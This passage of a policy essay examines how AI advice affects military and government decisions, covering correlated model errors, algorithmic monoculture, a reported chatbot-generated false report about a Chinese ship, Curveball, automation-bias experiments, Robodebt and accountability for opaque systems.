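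The models may share errors because they learned from much of the same public text and because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. A mistake in the answer key would also make models appear to share an error when all of them were correct, so the figures may be somewhat too high. But in war an enemy tries to create tempting wrong answers, and a convincing decoy could fool models from three companies as easily as a model from one.

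These tests measured errors of fact and prediction rather than recommendations, so their findings are consistent with the simulated crises, in which models often disagreed about whether to launch a nuclear strike. A leader who hears two models argue over the response may not notice that they have made the same mistake about the threat.

Shared errors weaken Hill and Blair's proposal to pass a plan to the commander when several separately developed AIs agree on it. Five systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.77 would provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Shared errors also make it less useful to have one model check another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will approve them.

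### Whether the models' errors pass to people

Shared error would spread further if people adopted the models' mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2023 the users' forecasts had moved slightly towards the models'. But both sets of forecasts were also closer to the truth, which people could have learned from the news. After Spiro allowed for this, a model forecast 10 points above the users' earlier one was associated with a rise of only about 0.2 points in the users' forecast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

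The test could easily have missed a real effect, because a study of this size would detect an effect as large as Spiro's estimate only 23 per cent of the time. Metaculus also takes the median of its users' forecasts, so a few people who copied ChatGPT would hardly have changed the result. Those users are experienced forecasters, and an officer with less practice and less time might defer more to an AI model.

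Spiro also compared the average errors of the models and the users on five topics. Before ChatGPT, the patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both groups overestimated the probability of a yes by 25 points. After ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared, but only 60 questions fell in the later period, and the change could easily be due to chance.

Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from human writing. Five topics are weak evidence for that, but if it is true, an analyst who asks a model to check a hunch may get the same hunch back. The analyst and the model would then count as fewer than two independent advisers, even if the analyst had never used a model before.

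### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if farmers have all planted the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make a group worse off even when nothing like a crop disease strikes.

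In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. However good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it.

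The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice. If the algorithm were no more accurate than an evaluator, the firm that chooses second would do better with its own separate ranking, because the shared ranking would leave it with a second choice. The second condition is that this firm does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is less likely to have taken the best candidate.

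Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or an evaluator. If that firm switched to an evaluator, it would do no worse, and it would then do better if its rival switched too. Both firms are therefore better off when both use evaluators. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it, but both would still do better if neither used it.

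This theorem depends on one firm's choice removing a candidate from the pool, so it does not apply directly to advisers who all answer the same question. A closer military example would be two patrols searching for missile launchers using the same ranked list of hiding places. If the list is wrong about the best place, the second patrol has to go to the list's second choice, when a fresh assessment might have sent it somewhere better. More generally, each office can have good reason to adopt the most accurate tool while ignoring what the whole government loses when every office does the same.

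That loss has a limit, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) extends the game to any number of firms and sources of advice, and proves that the best possible total is at most about twice what the firms achieve when each chooses for itself. The paper calls this result reassuring, but a group could still lose up to about half of the best possible total.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms beats a single one that is only as good as each of them. But they say a developer could combine the algorithms into one ensemble and give it to everyone. This would do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better, although they are unsure whether it is feasible. They also argue that bias may be easier to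 find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm. Similarly, a defence ministry could test one shared model more thoroughly than ten different ones.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which of them is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and a majority vote on only 84.3 per cent. The paper attributes the majority vote's lower score to correlated errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Weaker models outvoting the best one could also have lowered the score.

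### When one good model beats five advisers

A defender of shared models can argue that accuracy matters more than independence. Suppose the model's error has a variance of 1, and the error of each of five human advisers has a variance of 4. If the advisers' errors are independent, the variance of their average is 4/5, or 0.8, so their average is more accurate than the model. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 4 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 2.4, and the model is more accurate.

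The five advisers beat the model only if r is below about 0.06, which means their errors must be almost completely independent. Adding advisers lowers the variance of their average, but never below 4r, so if r is 0.25 or more, no number of them can beat the model. Senior officials in one government often read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so their errors are unlikely to be that independent. Replacing a shared model with a committee could therefore leave a leader with less accurate advice that is still far from independent.

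The example assumes that the model is much more accurate than any one adviser. In Spiro's comparison, Metaculus users were more accurate than the models, but the comparison used the users' combined forecast, and the models were old by the standards of late 2026. An armed force could measure both accuracy and correlation from its own records for frequent events, but it would have to guess them for nuclear crises. A leader can also combine the model with human advice, and the best weights depend on both accuracy and correlation.

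### When failing together is worse

Average error does not show whether ten offices failed in ten different crises or all in the same one. Suppose ten offices answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. If they all switch to a shared model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, their average error halves. But most of the independent offices would be wrong on the same question only about once in 6,800 cases, while offices sharing the model would all be wrong once in 20. A government that acts whenever most of its offices agree would then be about 340 times as likely to act on a false belief.

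Simultaneous failure matters most when safety depends on somebody objecting. When one office mistakes an exercise for an attack, another can point out the error only if it hasn't made the same mistake. The leader also loses disagreement as a warning sign. The estimates Obama heard about bin Laden's compound varied widely, which was evidence of how uncertain the intelligence was. If all his advisers had taken their estimate from one model, he might have heard a single number and thought the matter was settled.

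Relying on one source can be safer when any one person could do the damage alone. Suppose any one of ten ship captains could start a war by firing on the wrong vessel. If each misreads a situation 10 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If all ten rely on a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A navy could therefore reasonably give every captain the same identification system, while the government keeps its assessments separate for deciding whether to go to war.

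### The Chinese ship

Offices can share an error without sharing a model if they all receive the same report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

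The report began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of information. This difference would affect the remedy, because restricting what the chatbot can retrieve would not stop an analyst from pasting in the same material.

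The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes this as the kind of document military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The analyst sent out the report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that an AI chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

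The story rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays that four sources described the move to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN.

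The most famous line, that the report "almost started a war", is one person's opinion. CNN's wording, reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship* (2026), attributes it to the same source who called the report entirely false, though The Indian Express gives the impression that these were two different sources. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest instead of force. The preparations are better supported than the claim about how close the two countries came to war.

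One source also told CNN that similar false output from AI had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no numbers. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials said there was no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Some intelligence officials thought the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster.

The check worked, but only after the report had gone out across the military and preparations to intercept the ship had begun. Someone in the analyst's office could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the report went out, when correcting the mistake would have taken almost no effort.

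### How a guess becomes evidence

The claim about the ship looked more reliable at each step, although nobody had added evidence. The chatbot's answer was an inference from the manifest and other material, but in a standard report it looked like a finding that an analyst had checked. A reader who did not know the source of each statement could not tell which came from the manifest or the intercepted signals and which the chatbot had inferred.

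Losing track of where a claim came from does even more harm when other offices repeat it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, and a report of them is four times as likely if they are aboard as if they are not. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent.

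If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the correct probability is still 31 per cent, but an official who does not know that they share a source will calculate 88 per cent. This double counting can change a decision. If the harm from boarding an innocent ship equals the benefit of stopping a guilty one, boarding is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 50 per cent. The official would therefore order a boarding that the one original report does not justify.

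CNN's account does not show that anyone counted the ship report twice. But if five offices had each written an assessment based on it, a search of the files would have found six documents that agreed. A language model's summary of those files might have stated that several sources confirmed the cargo. Software could also help to prevent this error by linking every sentence to the original document and marking inferences as such, which people who retype one another's findings rarely do.

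### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

People made the same mistake before chatbots existed. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, known to American agencies as Curveball, sought asylum in Germany. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans shared his claims with American intelligence but would not let its officers question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on those claims without checking whether he was telling the truth.

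In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. It expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and described mobile plants for making them. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that virtually all the information about the mobile plants had come from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

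Some reports from other people seemed to confirm Curveball's story. But in May 2002, five months before the estimate, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that one of those people was also a fabricator. It failed to withdraw his report, and the estimate used it. Some CIA officers also doubted Curveball himself, but their doubts did not reach the political leaders who relied on his story.

Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the United States invaded Iraq the next month. Investigators never found the plants. In 2011 Curveball admitted to The Guardian that he had lied. The Bush administration had other reasons for invading and might have done so without his claims, but they made the public case for war look stronger.

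By the formula for independent advisers, 100 reports with perfectly correlated errors count as one. The agencies that signed the estimate had many documents about the mobile plants but almost no independent evidence. An analyst could have discovered this by tracing each document to its origin, without knowing whether Curveball was lying.

The ship case went better partly because officials could examine the underlying intelligence themselves, whereas the Americans who relied on Curveball could not question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency took about 20 months to circulate almost 100 reports from Curveball, but an analyst with a chatbot could write that many in a day. The number of reports that agree is therefore now an even poorer guide to the strength of the evidence.

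## How officers and officials respond to a model's advice

A model's error does harm only when somebody acts on it. In the case of the Chinese ship, an analyst accepted a chatbot's false answer, but officials who looked more closely rejected it. Experiments have found that some people follow bad advice from a machine and others refuse good advice. It matters a great deal which mistake is more common among those who advise on war.

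Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both failures to match reliance to accuracy. A single mistake rarely shows that someone has either. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 80 per cent of aircraft correctly and a program identifies 95 per cent. If the analyst cannot tell which cases the program gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. The analyst will then accept wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases, but this is not automation bias, because the program's accuracy warrants the reliance. Following the program when a clear photograph contradicts it would be automation bias.

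### Why a very accurate system is hard to check

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong guidance, as the analyst did with the ship's cargo. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert, as when an officer ignores unusual troop movements because the warning model did not flag them.

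Greater accuracy can make both errors more likely in the cases where the system fails. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. Errors are frequent, so the reviewer checks everything and catches perhaps 70 per cent of the errors, letting 60 through. If a better system makes only ten errors, the reviewer may mostly stop checking and let nine of the ten through.

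For routine work the better system is clearly preferable, since it leaves nine errors instead of 60. But the chance that the reviewer misses any given error has risen from 30 to 90 per cent. A government that relies on human review to stop a single disastrous recommendation would have a much weaker safeguard than it thinks.

Experience does not easily correct this. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, about 37 per cent of the people who have used it 100 times will never have seen it fail.

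### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 people from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

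Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to look and some of the features hidden. In each round they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer, though some rounds included no advice. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

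The main measure was how often people switched their answer after advice. In the paper's summary tables, the rate is 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public. The rates are lower in its comparison of the different kinds of advice, at 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

The cadets also responded more than the public to an adviser's record of testing, which is a good reason to trust it. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person, and the label "AI" alone is not a good reason for trust. Neither factor made much difference to how often the public switched.

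Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent, and members of the public in 143 of 1,592, or 9 per cent. The 516 and 1,592 trials include those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

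Part of the public's higher rate may have been sensible, since someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of the difference in rates, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

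Kahn and colleagues also reported algorithm aversion, meaning a failure to follow correct advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The aversion figures are probably too high, because they appear to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues describe counting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they give a total of 516. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, would have about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. Since the advice was right at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those.

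The finding on automation bias does not have this problem, because it includes only people who switched to a wrong answer. The cause of the difference between the groups is less certain. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. But more of the cadets were men, more had studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after the launch of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

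The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. And a cadet matching wing shapes is in a very different position from a general assessing what an adversary intends. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with mid-career and late-career officers.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A study with higher stakes found aversion, although many critics expected automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in full in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

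*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

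Under the threshold rule, a strike that would kill more civilians needs a higher probability that the target is real, so it is reasonable to approve fewer such strikes, whoever supplied the intelligence. Participants approved fewer of them when the intelligence came from the software, so they must have trusted the software's intelligence less or felt worse about acting on it to kill. Whether they were wrong depends on how accurate the software was compared with the officers.

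People who prefer human sources may still miss a machine's mistakes. If officers approved 80 per cent of the bad recommendations that came from people and 70 per cent of those that came from software, they would trust the software less but still approve most of its bad recommendations.

According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. However, greater willingness to approve recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias prompt people to verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a fluent paragraph about why a target is valid may only reassure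 an officer, who could check the target if given a link to the original photograph.

Testimony from the war in Gaza seems to contradict the experiment. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts what Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call in 2024 about Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and called himself "a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one in ten identifications was wrong. The Israeli military disputed this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders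 accepted.

Both the testimony and the experiment could be accurate. In an experiment no commander is demanding more targets, and a soldier who would be sceptical when working alone may approve them quickly under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with a bias in the operator. Training operators to be sceptical would then do little good.

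Caution about civilian deaths also depends on knowing how many to expect. Two people cited by the NZ Herald said that estimates of civilian harm in Gaza came from data-mining software that combined drone footage with mobile phone signals. If officers become wary only when the expected number of deaths is high, software that underestimates the number will make them less wary.

Even if officers are averse to a model's advice, they may not order fewer strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the human staff's targets but only 45 per cent of the system's, they would still approve about 8,200 a year instead of 90. Destruction could grow enormously even if each decision were careful and lawful.

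### When experts reject good advice

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, provides the best-known evidence that national security professionals are averse to advice from algorithms. In most of the experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

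Giving good advice too little weight can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose an expert's errors have a variance of 4, an algorithm's have a variance of 1, and the two sets of errors are independent. An expert who moves four-fifths of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's will have an error variance of 0.8. An expert who moves only one-fifth of the way will have an error variance of 2.6, which is lower than 4 but more than three times as high as it could be.

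A similar mistake in targeting can kill people. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, he cited an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification by US forces. If a system really would make fewer such mistakes, an officer who ignores it puts more civilians at risk.

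In the most famous case of a crew overriding correct data, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had recognised a civilian flight, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the flight had left, and linked it to the airliner. The crew trusted their equipment selectively, believing the one signal that fitted an attack and disregarding the data that did not.

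Algorithm aversion only partly explains the fatal mistake aboard the Vincennes. The crew thought the machine had shown them a military aircraft, so a general instruction to trust it might not have helped. The case is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a human veto as a safeguard in itself, because the crew made the mistake even though they had the final decision and correct data on board.

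### Planning with a model

Planning is closer to the work of senior staffs than aircraft identification is, but there is less evidence on it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team of staff officers playing a game about the Pacific used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

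The plan looked sound but needed resources that the team did not have. The players realised this only 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or plan one sees.

The player who still deferred to the model after the team had found the flaw in its plan is a clear example of automation bias, but this was one remark in one game. A flawed plan from a respected colonel might have influenced the team just as strongly, and we would need to compare the two cases to learn how much of the effect came from the plan being a machine's.

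In the other exercise, officers evidently did not just adopt the model's level of escalation. They were on a basic course for Army strategists and had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. However, neither the officers nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. The facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news, and the model did not correct that omission.

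Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the kind of inference that an unprecedented situation requires. The Taiwan example does not support so broad a conclusion, since nothing in the scenario mentioned the island and the model was already old by the standards of 2026. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. Their advice that planners should make models fail in exercises before relying on them in operations is more persuasive. A user who might otherwise go through 100 recommendations without seeing an error would then know what one looks like. The West Point results fit this advice, but no experiment has yet compared officers with and without such training.

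Yasir Atalan, a researcher at CSIS, has told the press about an experiment in which officers who saw escalatory recommendations from a model made more escalatory choices themselves. His description appears to be the only public account. *AI and the Future of Conflict*, the CSIS web page for Atalan's project, listed ten publications from July 2025 to January 2026, and none of their titles refers to the experiment. Without the number of officers, the size of the effect and the wording of the recommendations, readers cannot rely on the result, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment openly.

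### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers with the right answer. *Black Box Warfare* compared willingness to approve a strike when the information came from software with willingness when it came from an officer. That comparison does not require knowing whether the strike was justified. Logg and colleagues compared professionals with ordinary people. A single officer could follow wrong advice from an AI too often, still prefer advice from a human, and give both less weight than a member of the public would.

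Expertise may explain these results better than attitudes to machines do. The cadets, who knew the task better than the public, followed bad advice less, and Logg's professionals followed good advice less. Both results would be expected if people who are confident in their own skill give less weight to advice of any quality. That confidence protects them from a bad model but makes them less accurate when the model is good, which is a reason to doubt that experience alone will teach officers when to trust a model.

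People can reject bad advice only if they have a way to recognise it. A cadet could compare the picture with a guide in seconds, while the War College team needed half an hour to find the flaw in its plan. A claim that a foreign government is preparing to attack may be impossible to check before the leader has to act. The low rate of automation bias at West Point is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to strategic advice.

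The two groups also saw the advice at different stages. The cadets answered before they saw any advice, so they had a view of their own to compare with it. The War College team asked for the model's plan before making its own. This difference could partly explain why cadets kept their answers while the planners stuck to the model's plan, but the two tasks are too different to isolate the effect of order.

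Higher stakes made the Israeli participants more reluctant to use the software's information, but no experiment reproduces the stakes of a real crisis. Participants in a study know that nobody will die, and they may take more care because researchers are watching. The crew of the Vincennes were under real threat and had minutes to decide. Fear could make an officer examine a recommendation more closely or accept the first one that offers a way out.

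### Heads of government

No president or prime minister took part in these experiments. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes earlier crisis simulations whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. But those simulations varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, and did not test how they responded to advice from their own model.

A head of government might rely on a model's advice more than a cadet would, or less. Leaders usually have several advisers and sometimes have days to decide, so they have more chances to find a mistake. They also know less than their staff about the systems involved, and they take the blame if the decision goes wrong. That might make some leaders reluctant to act on a model's recommendation and others glad to have one to point to.

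The most important difference between these experiments and real decisions is that a leader may not know a model was involved. The participants at West Point and in *Black Box Warfare* knew whether their information came from software or a person. A leader who reads a one-page brief sees a claim from an intelligence agency or a general, even if it began as a model's inference, so algorithm aversion won't make the leader more skeptical of it. The Israeli participants were more willing to approve a strike when a human officer supplied the information, so a model's claim may gain trust because an officer presents it.

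## Authority and accountability when a model shapes the decision

A leader who does not know that a model supplied part of a brief cannot ask what the model left out. The model then has unaccountable authority, meaning that it influences the decision but no one can effectively question it. Staff and suppliers can have this kind of authority too, and rulers' private advisers have often had it. A model makes the problem worse if its part in the advice is harder to see, test or challenge than a person's.

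Causing an outcome, being responsible for it and having to answer for it are different. Suppose a contractor updates image-recognition software, and the new version labels fuel trucks as missile launchers. An officer passes the count of launchers to a minister, who orders a strike. The software helped to cause the strike, but nobody can sensibly blame or punish software. The contractor's engineers are responsible if they skipped a test that would have exposed the fault, because responsibility depends on what people knew and could have done. The minister has to answer to parliament even if no minister could have spotted the mistake.

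Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning after their release. An accountability gap exists when nobody has to answer for the harm. In the example, the engineers who skipped the test are plainly responsible, but they may never have to answer for it if the contract and the test results are secret.

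The argument that models create unaccountable authority has three premises: the model narrows the options a leader sees, nobody can fully inspect its reasoning, and so many people help make and use it that none of them controls the result. The leader who signs the order therefore answers for a choice they did not fully control.

A model does narrow a leader's options, but so does a chief of staff, every day. The leader can ask either one for the longer list, and the model's may have 40 options when a tired staff would have thought of ten. Narrowing gives a model unaccountable authority mainly when the leader doesn't know the list was cut or has no time to ask for the rest.

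### Robodebt

An automated calculation can go unchallenged even when it is simple enough for anyone to understand. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It compared welfare records with tax records and used simple division rather than AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and its method of calculating income was unlawful.

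Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. But employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. When the tax office's records disagreed with the welfare department's, the department asked the recipient to explain online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

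Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging turns her pay into A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, which is wrong for every one. To simplify the benefit rules, say that she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system would calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty would add A$585.

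The woman would then have to prove that she did not owe the money. Before the new scheme, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when a recipient could not explain the difference. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints Holmes's overview, counts 866,857 possible overpayments in the new scheme's first three target years. Recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to obtain the documents itself.

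In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. In trials that year, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Holmes concluded that if recipients made contact at the same rate under the full scheme, 60 per cent of cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

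Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces Holmes's account of what happened to later warnings. In 2016 senior managers reported record reviews and savings to the minister but left out their staff's concerns. In January 2017 a whistle-blower disclosed that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, officials concealed the 2014 legal advice. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, an academic who later analysed the data for the Commission, says he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have done it.

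The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Holmes also noted that some people with alleged debts had died by suicide, and that neither department had responded to their deaths by reviewing the whole scheme.

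The warnings failed for institutional reasons. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, a senior lawyer kept quiet because she knew her advice was unwelcome, and the Ombudsman depended on the departments for information. An armed force would repeat the mistake about the burden of proof if it treated a model's warning as true until an analyst disproved it. The analyst would then be in the same position as the woman without payslips. A president has far more power than she had to demand the evidence, but people living near a target are worse off than she was because they don't even get a letter notifying them.

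### Secrecy around an opaque system

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor and former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks describes one black box inside another. The inner box is an AI system whose workings its users cannot fully explain. The outer box is the national security establishment, which keeps its decisions, its data and many of its errors secret. Legislators and judges usually see little of what happens there, and even officials with full clearance may not understand the model. Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the president must approve and report to the intelligence committees.

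Robodebt suggests that official secrecy can do great damage even without an opaque model. Anyone could have checked the scheme's income averaging by hand, but officials hid the fact that the scheme depended on it. A ministry could likewise conceal the errors of a perfectly explainable model. It could also be fairly open about an opaque one by showing a legislature how often the model's forecasts had been right.

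An inquiry needs a justification it can test, because nobody can fully inspect the reasoning of a model or a general, and people often invent reasons after the fact. With a model, the inquiry can remove one intercepted message from the input, run the question again and see whether the recommendation changes. This works only if someone has kept the exact version of the model, the instructions and the documents. Because models often answer the same question differently, the inquiry would also have to run the question many times, both with and without the message. An inquiry can't rerun a general's decision this way, but a general can testify under oath and lose a career, which gives the general a reason to admit before the decision that the evidence is thin.

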